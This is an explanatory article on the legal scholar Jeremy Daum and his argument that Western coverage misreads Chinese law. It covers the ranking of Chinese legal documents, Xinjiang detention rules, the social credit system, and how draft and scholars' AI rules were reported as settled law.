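# Jeremy Daum on how Western coverage misreads Chinese technology law

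## Who Jeremy Daum is and why he thinks Chinese legal texts matter

Jeremy Daum is a scholar of Chinese law, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and the founder of China Law Translate, a collaborative website that publishes English translations and analysis of Chinese laws, regulations and drafts. For years he has argued that Western journalists and governments misread China's rules on technology. His best-known criticism is of the belief that China gives every citizen a "social credit score". Foreign reports of Chinese rules on artificial intelligence raise similar questions. His corrections rest on a broader claim that outsiders can learn a good deal about what the Chinese state is going to do if they read the published texts closely and know which are binding.

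### From criminal procedure to China Law Translate

Daum's main subject is criminal procedure, especially the treatment of juveniles and the mentally ill, according to his biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China. He came to technology later. He spent more than a decade on joint legal reform projects in China and co-wrote a book that explains American death penalty law to Chinese readers. He lived in Beijing for years, left as the Covid pandemic began, and has since returned to the United States, as The Wire China noted in 2025.

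Living in China shaped Daum's criticism of Western coverage. In The China Project's *How China’s laws and social credit system actually work* (2022), he told Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica Podcast, that the China of the English-language press sometimes seemed a different place from the one he lived in. He began correcting stories and called the habit "China Snopes", after the American fact-checking site.

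The translation site grew out of a more practical problem. In 2013 China's revised Criminal Procedure Law had 290 articles. The Supreme People's Court had added an interpretation of 548 articles, the national prosecutors' office one of 708, and the police ministry another 376 articles. Together these came to 1,922 articles on criminal procedure. Foreign specialists were translating the same passages separately and rarely sharing the results.

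China Law Translate splits each document into sentences. In translation mode, a reader can click the dot after any sentence to see the original and type a translation, which then replaces the old version for every visitor. Untranslated sentences stay in Chinese. The software keeps all earlier versions, so an editor can undo vandalism or a bad guess, and readers can argue over terms in the comments. Volunteers could at first work anonymously, but by 2022 Daum required an account because he wanted to know who had done the translating.

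In 2015 the blog China Law & Policy, which also contributes to the site, asked Daum how he guaranteed accuracy. He laughed and said that he didn't. Any reader can correct a mistake, but only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the translation panel, so a few people made the corrections. The *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the US Congress had still cited the site. Its busiest pages included draft laws on domestic violence and counter-terrorism, which others were unlikely to translate.

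Daum thinks few people can do this work, because it takes more than fluent Chinese. Law is "already a kind of second language", he told the blog, and a translator has to know both legal systems to find the English term that serves the same function as the Chinese one. One example, though not Daum's, is *guizhang*, a name for documents that Chinese ministries issue. The official English version of China's Legislation Law translates the word as "rules" and keeps "regulations" for documents of higher rank, but China Justice Observer's *China Launches National Database of Government Regulations* (2023) translates it as "regulations". Both translations are reasonable, but a reader who sees both can easily mistake a ministry's rule for something the cabinet issued.

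### Which documents bind

A text's rank matters because Chinese authorities publish many documents that look like law, but only some of them are law. The *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), available in English from China Daily, governs how laws are made and ranks the binding texts. Documents below those are only partly binding or not binding at all.

| Document | Who issues it | Does it bind? |
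|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee | Yes; only the constitution ranks higher |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Yes; ranks below laws |
| Local regulation | People's congresses of provinces and larger cities, and their standing committees | Yes, within the area; may not contradict the texts above |
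| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Yes, within limits that laws and the State Council set |
| Technical standard | Government standards bodies and ministries | Mandatory standards do; recommended ones do not, unless a binding rule or a contract requires them |
| Policy plan | Party bodies, the State Council or ministries | Directs officials; creates no legal duties for citizens or firms by itself |
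| Draft for comment | The authority that is preparing the text | No |
| Scholars' draft | Academics, on their own account | No; it has no official status |

A bill normally goes through three sessions of the legislature, typically over six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a site that follows the National People's Congress. After a Standing Committee session, the draft is normally open for public comment for at least 30 days. Foreign readers therefore often see a text long before it has legal force, and the final version may differ. One example is the CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI.

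Most of China's AI rules are departmental rules, which rank below laws and State Council regulations. They include the Interim Measures, the binding rules on public generative AI services that took effect on 15 August 2023. On paper, Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars ministries from using such rules to cut citizens' rights or add to their duties without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Until the law was amended in 2023, only two categories of State Council agency could issue departmental rules, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains. The amended article also lets other "bodies prescribed by law" issue them.

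Titles are a poor guide to a document's legal rank. Most national statutes have "Law" in the name, but a few are called "regulations", "rules" or "measures", and those words also appear on documents of much lower rank. A reader has to check who adopted the text and who signed it. The President promulgates laws, the Premier signs State Council regulations, and the head of a department signs its rules.

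### Does law matter in a one-party state?

Many people who follow China would call all this sorting pointless. The Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, so in their view it does what it likes regardless of the documents. Article 3 of the Legislation Law gives them some support by placing all legislation under the Party's leadership. Daum also concedes a good deal to them. In *Untrustworthy*, an essay for a European University Institute forum, he wrote that China has no independent courts to check the police and no free media to expose abuses, and that its government ranks individual rights below social order.

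Critics say China has "rule by law", in which the government sets rules that everyone else must follow, and lacks the rule of law, in which people have rights and can use the courts against the government. Even under rule by law, Daum told Kuo, it matters what the rules are. If the law is just whatever the Party wants, he said, "let's research the laws and see what the Party wants." Chinese agencies publish new rules every week, and he finds that people who read them are surprised less often. Policy plans also help, although they don't bind citizens. He says a reader can almost tick off which regulation fulfils which item of a five-year plan.

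Daum also says that Chinese officials want to appear to comply with their own laws, at home and abroad, so an outsider who can show that they are breaking one has some leverage over them. He considers this leverage limited, because the government can change its laws whenever it likes and wants to keep a "fig leaf of legality". His Yale colleague Taisu Zhang sees a similar motive on a larger scale. In The China Project's *The CCP’s search for legitimacy in legality* (2023), Zhang describes a government that once justified itself mainly by its performance and now relies more on legality, which is again different from the rule of law.

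Evidence that Chinese legal texts help forecast policy does not necessarily show that they can be used to restrain officials, or the reverse, and Xinjiang is a hard test of both claims.

### Xinjiang as a test

From April 2017, authorities in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs live, sent very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims to what the government calls vocational education and training centres. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), could not confirm a total but concluded that the detainees were a substantial share of the region's Muslim minorities. Kuo suggested to Daum that this proves law does not matter in China, but Daum replied that it shows the opposite.

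The published rules did allow a careful reader to see in the spring of 2017 that ordinary Muslims were now suspects. That March, a month before the referrals began, the regional legislature passed a regulation on "de-extremification" that listed 15 signs of extremism. They included irregular beards, certain names for children, refusing to watch state television and obstructing family planning policy. Daum thought the list was deliberately broad, so that officials could treat any sign of religious feeling as a problem.

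Such a reader would have found mass detention much harder to foresee. The regulation did not expressly authorise the centres until officials revised it in October 2018, and no public text indicated the scale. Daum says he went to the documents after first hearing about the detentions, so they helped him explain a policy already under way rather than predict it.

The law failed as a restraint. Under national legislation, only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can authorise depriving people of their liberty, and the Legislation Law forbids them to delegate that power, even to the State Council. The national Counter-Terrorism Law allowed the police to hold people for minor offences for up to 15 days, and anything longer had to go through the criminal courts. Former detainees told OHCHR that they had spent between two and eighteen months in the centres. None had seen a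 lawyer or learned at the outset how long they would stay. Daum calls the detentions extra-legal because the state locked people up without a basis in its own law.

On 9 October 2018, two months after a UN committee had questioned China about the camps, Xinjiang's legislature revised two regional texts. South China Morning Post's *China changes law to recognise 're-education camps' in Xinjiang* reported that a new clause let governments at county level and above set up training centres to "educate and transform" people influenced by extremism. *China legalizes Muslim internment camps* (2018), from the German broadcaster DW, accepted that the revision made the camps legal.

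On the day of DW's report, the law professor Donald Clarke (2018) pointed out in *No, New Xinjiang Legislation Does not Legalize Detention Centers* that the revisions did not legalise detention, because a regional legislature has no power to authorise it. Even if it had that power, he added, the de-extremification regulation mentioned training centres without making attendance compulsory or setting out a procedure for sending anyone there. Daum published an explainer on the revisions the same day, and OHCHR later cited it for the argument that the revisions did not meet the requirements of Chinese law. Daum told China Law & Policy in 2021 that the regional rules supply "a legal basis but not a sufficient legal basis". The one exception was that the Counter-Terrorism Law provided for this kind of placement for people who had served a sentence for terrorism or extremism and whom a court still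 thought dangerous.

The mistake in the "legalised" headlines shows why it is useful to know how Chinese legal documents rank. The headlines credited the Chinese government with more legal authority for the camps than it had. An accurate reading strengthened the case against the camps, and campaigners could use it. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP condemns “Legalization” of internment camps* (2018) put the word in quotation marks and referred readers to China Law Translate for the text.

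Daum believes the legal argument itself helped move officials. He says critics who could point to a gap in China's own law asked sharper questions and sometimes got answers, while officials revised the documents, "although inadequately". The order of events is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it. His explainer and Clarke's article both appeared two days after the revision, so neither can have prompted it, and criticism of the camps was coming from many directions by then. There is better evidence that officials cared about appearing to act legally. OHCHR found indications that they tried to regularise detentions after the fact around October 2018. Some detainees described sessions where they had to choose their offence from a list of 75 or 72, with no lawyer present.

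In 2019 the government began arguing in white papers, which are policy statements and not law, that the camps were a lenient alternative to prosecution. Daum had a low opinion of this choice, since Chinese courts convict 99.9% of defendants and someone whose offence carried at most 15 days of detention could be held in a camp for far longer. The government maintains that the camps closed in 2019. OHCHR could not confirm this and warned that the rules behind them were still in place.

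So concern for legality changed the documents and the official explanations, but there is little evidence that it led to anyone's release. That is roughly what one would expect if the law were only cover for the policy. Daum's case for reading the texts still holds after Xinjiang, mostly because reading them helps people understand what the state is doing and argue with it on its own terms. But his case gives no reason to expect Chinese law to restrain a policy the leadership is committed to.

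Daum's view of Xinjiang is also part of why he dislikes "techno-authoritarianism", a popular term for describing China. He thinks it confuses authoritarian governments' use of technology with technology that is itself tyrannical because it shapes what people see and do. He sees what has happened in Xinjiang as a matter of ethnic hatred, and says the forced assimilation would continue without the technology. He suspects reporters favour the technological angle because it seems new and because readers everywhere worry about being watched. He may be right about the motive for the campaign, but technology did play a part in it. Former detainees told OHCHR that officials had sent people to the centres for downloading WhatsApp, and Daum himself cites Xinjiang in his essay as confirmation of fears about invasive data collection.

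What Daum and his readers have written and said points to four faults in Western coverage. Writers frame Chinese rules as instruments of authoritarian control before reading them, rely on poor translations, mistake drafts for law, and ignore whether and how officials enforce the rules. This list is reconstructed from scattered articles and interviews and should not be read as Daum's own theory.

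## The social credit system and the score that does not exist

Many people outside China believe that its government tracks everything citizens do and uses an algorithm to turn the results into a single score that decides how each person may live. In 2018 the US vice president, Mike Pence, called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life" and listed it beside internet censorship and the detentions in Xinjiang. Daum replied in a podcast, quoted in The China Project's *Social credit system*, that after months of translating the rules he had found "pretty mundane regulatory law with only a few new wrinkles".

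Daum first looked into social credit because of his work on criminal procedure. He wondered whether it was a back door for officials to punish people without taking them to court. He told Kuo in The China Project's 2022 interview that he soon decided it was not, and that "almost everything I was reading was simply wrong". Daum accepts that a social credit system exists, but people often think he denies it because they take the phrase to mean the score.

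### Three programmes under one name

The name "social credit system" covers three programmes. Daum wrote in 2019 that they have different goals, methods and even terminology. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, runs a financial credit register that helps lenders judge whether a borrower will repay. Regulators keep records and blacklists of people and firms that break the law, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, oversees that work. The third programme is moral education, in which schools and publicity campaigns teach honesty and officials pick out role models. Daum photographed a display of three "model families" near his home and guessed that their prize was a fruit basket.

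The regulators mostly use information that the government already creates in its ordinary work, such as permits, business registrations and penalties. The main change is that more people can see it. In the past, perhaps only food-safety inspectors knew that a company had broken food-safety law, but now other agencies, and usually the public, can look up the violation. In *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018), a two-part interview with China Law & Policy, Daum said one reason for the change was that companies caught selling unsafe food used to reincorporate under another name and carry on. A single identity number now ties the record to the company and to the people who run it.

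According to Daum, the social credit system does not take purchases, friendships or online posts into account. At a 2020 event summarised in Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'*, he added that there was no sign that agencies were pooling surveillance data for the system, and that the rules called for ordinary spreadsheets.

Serious violations can put a person or firm on a blacklist. Each agency sets the criteria for its own field, and most of these require the agency to warn the person or firm before listing them. Agencies also keep "red lists" of model performers and watch lists for lesser offences. Under agreements between agencies, a blacklisting in one field can bring penalties in others, a practice known as joint punishment. If the food regulator blacklists a company for selling tainted food, for example, the company may find it harder to get permission to run a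 securities business.

The penalties that made headlines abroad come almost entirely from the courts' list of "judgment defaulters", people and firms that can comply with a court judgment but refuse to. They may not buy plane tickets or travel on the best trains, and their children may not attend expensive private schools. The restrictions are meant to stop people who owe money under a judgment from spending it on luxuries. When the defaulter is a company, they can also apply to its chief executive. Daum recalled that courts had added more than 220,000 names in September 2018 alone. In one place, anyone who phoned a defaulter heard a recorded warning instead of a ringing tone. Defaulters can get off the list by complying or by proving that they can't. The aviation authorities also ban people from flying for attacking gate staff or leaving securities fines unpaid.

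Daum himself objects that the courts' list treats all judgments alike, so that someone who fails to make a formal apology can face the same restrictions as a polluter who refuses to clean up. The Wall Street Journal commentary *China’s Chilling ‘Social Credit’ Blacklist* (2017) describes such a case. A Beijing court ordered a lawyer named Li to apologise for defamation, then rejected his written apology as "insincere", partly because he had dated it 1 April. Li had forgotten the matter by the time he discovered that he was on the blacklist and could not buy a plane ticket.

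Chinese lawyers also argue about whether joint punishment is legal, because it is unclear what gives an aviation authority the power to ban someone from flying for an unpaid court debt. Agreements between agencies are not among the binding texts that the Legislation Law ranks.

### Why a regulator would not want one number

Daum likes to explain the problem with a single score by comparing it to restaurant hygiene grades. Restaurants in New York and other cities display these grades in the window so that diners can tell whether the food is safe. If inspectors also counted the owner's taxes and how often the chef visited his grandmother, the grade would no longer tell diners that. Similarly, regulators want to know which firms to inspect more often, and a firm's record in their own field is the best guide. Daum calls the single score "turning big data into small data", because it hides the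 detail that made the data useful. He allows that violations elsewhere might reveal something about a firm's general willingness to follow rules.

This argument works for a government that wants to inspect kitchens but less well for one that wants obedience, since a crude score could be enough for handing out rewards and punishments. Better evidence is that Daum found no mention of a social credit score in the 2014 plan that launched the system or in any other high-level document on it.

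There is a financial score, however. Daum said in 2018 that the central bank's personal reports listed debts and assets without one. But Anne Cheung and Yongxi Chen, legal scholars and critics of the system, write in *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) that the bank's credit centre developed a scoring model in 2014 similar to the American FICO score, and that commercial banks have followed or considered it. Such a score estimates whether someone will repay a loan, which is very different from rating them as a citizen.

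### How the score became famous

Part of the confusion began with a real score from a private company. Many Chinese people had never had a loan or a credit card, so the authorities let eight companies experiment with other ways of predicting repayment. The best known was Sesame Credit, from Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online shopping group Alibaba. Its creators boasted that its score could measure a person's trustworthiness. But the score mostly reflected how much people used Alibaba's own services, which gave the company a conflict of interest and was little help in predicting whether they would repay. None of the eight got a licence for its system. Sesame Credit carried on as what Daum calls a loyalty programme "with amazing swagger", which offered perks such as waived deposits and did not penalise low scores. RADII's *Into the Black Mirror* found that news reports had nonetheless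 described it as mandatory and government-run.

Translation made the misunderstanding worse. *Zhengxin*, the Chinese term for the financial register, means "credit reporting", and Daum uses that translation because it does not imply a score. Others often translate the term as "credit scoring", according to Brookings' *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real*.

Daum thinks the belief has lasted because the fear predates the Chinese system. An episode of the British television series *Black Mirror* had already shown a society in which people rate one another, and he suggests that audiences took "social credit" as the name for something they already dreaded. Jokes about losing social credit points have spread back to China, where people know that no such score exists. He told Kuo in 2022 that he had given up hope of dispelling the myth. Four years later, Kuo and two other scholars were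 still correcting it in *Governing Digital China, with Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo* (Kuo, 2026).

### The local scores

Some Chinese local governments have scored their residents. Daum regards these schemes as publicity campaigns for honesty, with small rewards and almost no penalties. Shanghai's app was voluntary, and the city's social credit regulation did not mention it. Daum wrote in 2019 that people lost points in the local schemes for breaking legal obligations, and that most citizens had never heard of even the best-known schemes.

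Some schemes were harsher than that. The small city of Rongcheng gave every resident 1,000 points in 2013. *China just announced a new social credit law. Here's what it means*, Zeyi Yang's 2022 article for *MIT Technology Review*, carried by Pearls and Irritations, reports that a 2016 rule deducted 50 points for "spreading harmful information" online. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly distributing letters online about a medical dispute.

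The best evidence against Daum's account comes from a city of one million people that the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call "Meritown". SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises their study of the city's 2019 rules and their interviews with more than 100 residents and officials. Every adult had a score, which 389 rules could raise or lower. Only 66% of the punishable acts were offences under existing laws and regulations. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Top scorers got discounts on heating, while people with the lowest grade, D, faced police monitoring. Public employees had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion.

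The study is not evidence of a national score, because Meritown had the broadest scheme of its kind and only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had such schemes. But it does show that Daum was wrong to describe local scoring as harmless publicity for existing rules. The central government was also worried, and in December 2020 it told local authorities to punish only conduct that was already illegal. Rongcheng later dropped some of its criteria and let residents opt out.

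### What the caricature does

The imagined score is a good example of the confusion Daum sees in the term "techno-authoritarianism". He describes a system in which an authoritarian government shares its files, while the popular picture is of an algorithm that conditions everyone's behaviour.

He accepts that the surveillance in Xinjiang needs watching, but he attributes the campaign there to ethnic hatred. He told China Law & Policy that it had little to do with social credit. He concluded from Xinjiang that the Chinese state already has "very blunt, straightforward tools for control" and doesn't need to invent a score. DigiChina's *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems—So Far* makes nearly the same argument, but it acknowledges Daum's help, so its support is not fully independent.

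Daum thinks the caricature draws attention away from real abuses in China, a worry that CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, shares. He thinks it also affects how people judge their own governments and companies. If China stands for the worst case, he argues, exaggerated accounts of it make anything less invasive look acceptable and "lower our guard" against commercial surveillance at home.

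This second effect is plausible, but Daum offers no evidence for it, and one of his examples suggests the opposite. He told Kuo in 2022 that, from what he had heard, people planning the EU's rules on AI were certain they wanted to ban autonomous weapons and citizen scores "like China's Social Credit System". He thought that they and the UN had responded to a misreading. If he is right, the caricature led Europeans to raise their standards.

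In April 2021, the European Commission proposed banning public authorities from using AI to give people a general "social score". The proposal did not name China, but readers made the connection. In *Social Credit System in China*, the legal scholar En-Chia Kuo (2024) describes it as a ban on AI in "social credit". The final AI Act of 2024 extended the ban to private companies. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context.

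So the wording fits Daum's account but does not prove what the drafters had in mind. China's joint punishments can also fairly be described as penalties in unrelated contexts, although the courts' list would probably escape the ban because it does not depend on AI. Daum's worry has some support, since the drafters banned the extreme case but left ordinary credit scoring legal in the EU under stricter rules.

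In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which rules out using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Daum noted that China signed up to it, and he took this to mean that Chinese officials did not think "social scoring" described their own system. China's agreement is weak evidence for that, because it also accepted the wording on mass surveillance.

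### The critics' best case

Daum's 2019 essay was a reply to the philosopher Wessel Reijers. By Daum's account, Reijers defined a social credit system as one that tracks many everyday behaviours, uses rewards and punishments, and has a score that combines unrelated activities into one profile of a person. Daum answered that this definition came from neither Chinese law nor practice. It does fail to describe the national system, but it fits Meritown quite well.

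Cheung and Chen's argument does not depend on a single score. They define a "data state" as one that can comprehensively monitor, evaluate and control people by turning their lives into data, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. They accept that the Chinese system is fragmented but reject the conclusion that it is "merely mundane". They argue that by the end of 2020 the state appeared to have the standards, shared databases and joint punishment mechanisms it had planned. It was also requiring "integrity dossiers" on students and credit records on people in certain professions. If it fully combined the financial, regulatory and moral programmes and linked them to its other data projects, officials could judge people by their files, which would come to matter more than the people themselves.

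That is a forecast, and the technology was not close to it at the time. MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* called social credit the least digitised of China's technological monitoring schemes. Yang quotes the analyst Kendra Schaefer, who knew of no case in which automated data collection had led to automatic sanctions without a human regulator. But MERICS also saw an acute risk that "credit" would become an arbitrary label carrying disproportionate punishments, and officials don't need advanced technology to use it that way.

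Daum and Chen disagree more deeply about the system's relationship to law. In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations* (2021), Daum calls the system an extension of the law that cannot make rules of its own. In *A Déjà Vu?*, Chen sees a departure from China's usual way of governing through formal law. Joint punishment is a good argument for Chen's view, because it adds consequences that the original law may not have included. Daum told China Law & Policy that some people feared joint punishment would spread until anyone who broke the rules became a kind of outlaw. He did not think this was happening in 2018.

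He makes other substantial concessions. He warns that real-name registration for phones and internet accounts lets the state link records of a person's private life, which could expose gay people or Christians to discrimination. Social credit rules say a good deal about privacy, but they protect people's data from companies and thieves far more than from the government. People can in theory challenge a blacklisting, but he admits that the remedies might be unreliable in a country without independent courts. He also concedes that the "integrity" part of the system is vague, and that enforcing a bad law better is no improvement, as with China's limits on speech. In a 2021 article that Yang quotes, Daum wrote that the system is "no better or worse than the laws it enforces".

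### Where the system stands in 2025 and 2026

China still has no national social credit law. The government published a draft in November 2022, which Daum thought added little to existing local rules. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Meanwhile, the government has relied on policy documents. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to improve social credit system* (2025) reported 23 new measures from the Party and the State Council, meant to bring every type of person and organisation under unified rules. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted that China still had neither a comprehensive social score nor better protection of citizens from state control.

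Local credit points still exist. The NDRC's action plan for 2024 and 2025, which Daum analysed when it came out, encourages local governments to use credit points to reward people in areas such as health care, childcare and travel. It also calls for credit records on civil servants, lawyers and other professionals.

The larger change concerns companies. A national standard for a "comprehensive score" took effect on 1 June 2025. The score draws on a company's penalties, blacklistings, and environmental and tax ratings, according to *Comprehensive Score* (Zumholz, 2025). On 29 March 2026, the General Office of the State Council told the NDRC to assess each company's overall record, normally on a four-grade scale from A to D (*Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, 2026). Regulators in each industry are to factor the overall result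 into their own ratings, and a company with a D overall cannot get an A from any of them. The plan forbids officials to use the grades to justify illegal barriers to market entry or cuts to public services to which companies are entitled.

This is close to the restaurant grade that Daum thought no regulator would want. Under the new plan, a food company with an overall D could not get an A from the food regulator, even if its kitchens were clean. The grades apply only to businesses, so he is still right that China has no such score for citizens. But the Chinese government has adopted a general score for companies, even though Daum argued that such a score would be useless to regulators.

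## Draft AI rules reported as settled law

Foreign reports on social credit described a score that the rules did not contain. A report on China's AI rules can describe a text accurately and still mislead readers if the text is only a draft. The clearest example is China's first set of rules on generative AI (the technology behind chatbots and image generators), which changed a good deal in the three months between the draft and the final version.

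The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and took comments until 10 May. Later in April, Kuo discussed it with Daum and Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, in The China Project's *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*.

### Daum's reading of the draft

Daum, who had translated the draft for China Law Translate, thought it covered almost the same ground as China's rules on "deep synthesis", which had taken effect only that January. Regulators had written those rules mainly with deepfakes in mind, but the definition included computer-generated text, images, voice and video of any kind. He was surprised to see an update so soon. Schaefer attributed it to ChatGPT, which had arrived in the meantime and raised questions about training data that the deepfake rules had not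 addressed.

Daum found the most problems in the draft's article on training data. It would have required companies to guarantee that their data was true and accurate, a standard he called unworkable. His example was an old picture of a unicorn. The picture is false, since unicorns don't exist, but a digital copy can be an accurate reproduction of a famous artist's work. It is hard to say whether a company could lawfully train a model on the copy. Schaefer added that the requirement would rule out training on the open internet, which is full of inaccurate material.

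Daum thought the draft's copyright clause was circular. It prohibited training data that infringed intellectual property rights, but it is unsettled, in China as elsewhere, whether training a model on someone's work infringes their rights at all, so developers could not tell from the clause which data they could use. Copyright has exceptions, and Daum expected the answer to depend on matters such as whether the model's output competes with the original.

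His third objection was weaker. He asked whether the draft would require consent from everyone whose personal information appeared in the data, including a stranger in the background of a street photograph. But the draft also accepted other procedures permitted by law in place of consent.

Daum sorted the draft's aims into five groups: content control, preventing discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation, and privacy and data protection. He said that censorship takes an unusual form in China, but that other countries are also trying to deal with the other four.

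### What changed by July

Schaefer reminded listeners that "this is a draft regulation". She expected companies to tell the CAC that the accuracy requirement would ruin them, and said that comparing the draft with the final text would probably show what they had complained about. Daum said the regulators can move quickly partly because they are willing to walk back some of their rules.

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July. Three days later, China Law Translate published an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The site also published a chart comparing the draft with the final rules. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has English versions of both the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), and the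 final rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Its version of the final rules uses China Law Translate's translation.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public in mainland China | Services to the public in mainland China; organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt |
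| Accuracy of training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to make data more true, accurate, objective and diverse |
| Intellectual property | Training data may not contain infringing content | Data and models must have lawful sources, and providers may not infringe rights that others lawfully hold |
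| Personal information in training data | Consent, or another procedure the law allows | Consent, or another situation the law allows |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Required before any service to the public | Required for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |

The accuracy requirement changed most. The draft made a provider responsible for ensuring that its data was accurate, but the final rules only require it to show that it is working to improve the data. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a shift from "outcome-based to conduct-based obligations", which recognises that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of data taken from the internet.

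The copyright clause in the Interim Measures is longer than the draft's but still circular. It bars providers from infringing rights that others lawfully hold, but the Measures do not specify whether training infringes those rights. Daum's objection to the draft therefore also applies to the binding text.

The change in scope looks large in the English versions because the draft seems to cover even a laboratory that never offers its model to anyone. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering research and development only when the developer serves the public, in which case the final text mostly clarified the scope. Sun and Zeng note that readers of the draft were unsure what "the public" meant, for example when a company licensed a model for internal use. Under either reading, the final text expressly exempts companies that use generative AI only in-house.

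The agencies also dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a duty to retrain a model within three months so that it would not repeat prohibited content. They removed a protection for users as well, a ban on providers profiling them based on what they typed. The final rules also added provisions, including a power to block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

Sun and Zeng write that several of the changes "appear" to have resulted from feedback by legal experts, research institutes and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies may have had their own reasons, since three of the six that joined the CAC in issuing the rules are responsible for promoting technology and industry.

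Anyone who took the April text as settled would therefore have been wrong about what companies had to guarantee and which of them had to file their algorithms. This mistake is easy to make. Kuo introduced the text as a draft but called it "the new rules" a few sentences later. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, wrote of "the new regulations" in an article that used Daum's translation and predicted a "head-on collision" between China's AI ambitions and its censorship. This wording doesn't prove that either misunderstood the text's status, but someone who encounters only the phrase will probably assume that the rules are in force.

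Specialists also disagree about what to call these documents. China Justice Observer said the draft was "not a law" because the CAC had issued it. That is correct about its legal rank, but the same is true of the final version, which binds companies. The more important fact in April was that the draft did not yet bind anyone. Sun and Zeng call the Interim Measures an "administrative regulation", a term the Legislation Law reserves for texts from the State Council. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* described them more clearly for a general reader, as "a binding national regulation, not a law".

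### Quick fixes and long-term plans

Daum's complaint in the interview was broader than the confusion of drafts with law. He called the draft "a band aid", a quick response to an emerging problem. Daum agrees with Bill Clinton that regulating the internet is like nailing Jell-O to a wall. In his view, Chinese regulators add new rules each time the internet changes, which is why there are separate rules on livestreaming, comment sections, messaging and algorithms.

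The government also makes plans that take years to carry out. Schaefer had described a project to connect data centres in eight hubs across the country, so that companies in the crowded east could use spare computing power in the west. Daum gave the plan for a regulated data market as another example. He said foreign governments and media find it easy to treat these rules and plans "all sort of as equal" and to seize on whatever is newest.

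He named no government or news outlet, so his complaint is hard to check. It also holds better for some readers than others. The data-centre plan may well matter more than the Interim Measures to someone trying to understand where Chinese AI policy is going, but a company about to release a chatbot has more reason to care about the Measures, because they create legal duties for it and the plan does not. Foreign reporters who write for businesses therefore have good reason to follow the newest rule, provided they say what kind of document it is.

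### A professors' proposal as "China's proposed AI law"

Translation can make a text seem more official than it is. In March 2024, a group of Chinese scholars published a model AI law labelled 学者建议稿 (*xuezhe jianyi gao*), which means a draft that scholars propose. That May, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It translates the label as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", which sounds like a government bill sent to academics for their opinions. CSET's web page introducing the translation, which has the same title, strengthens this impression by calling the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law".

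The translation itself contains the evidence against this reading. It credits the draft to a "drafting expert group" of six academics from law schools and other universities and one engineer from a research academy. The Chinese text came from a university institute's social media account. When Chinese authorities ask for comments on their own drafts, they normally use a different label, *zhengqiu yijian gao*, as the CAC did in April 2023. The English phrase wrongly implies that the scholars were giving suggestions on someone else's draft, when they had written the draft themselves.

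Other translators avoided the problem. In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law with a similar label. An editor's note in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) calls it an "unofficial scholars' draft". AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists the CSET translation under both names, so the same document appears there with a correct label and a misleading one.

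This example fits Daum's view that a translator of law needs more than fluent Chinese, though the example is not his. Article 24 of the 2024 proposal would let developers train models on copyrighted work without permission or payment, if the use differs from the work's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. CSET's summary mentions this near the top. A reader who thought the proposal was a government bill would conclude that Beijing had answered the copyright question that the Interim Measures left open, when seven experts had only suggested an answer.

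The two proposals also deal with different concerns, so it would be odd to treat both as the state's position. The Academy's version would create a National AI Office and a "negative list" of risky products. Developers would need a permit before beginning research on anything on the list, and the person in charge would have to be a Chinese citizen. Foreign companies would have good reason to worry if a ministry had proposed such a rule.

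Scholars' drafts are still worth reading. Sun and Zeng called the Academy's text "a likely precursor" to a broader AI law, and scholars who write such drafts may later advise the officials who write the actual law. But these drafts show what some experts want, and a ministry's draft is much better evidence of what the government wants.

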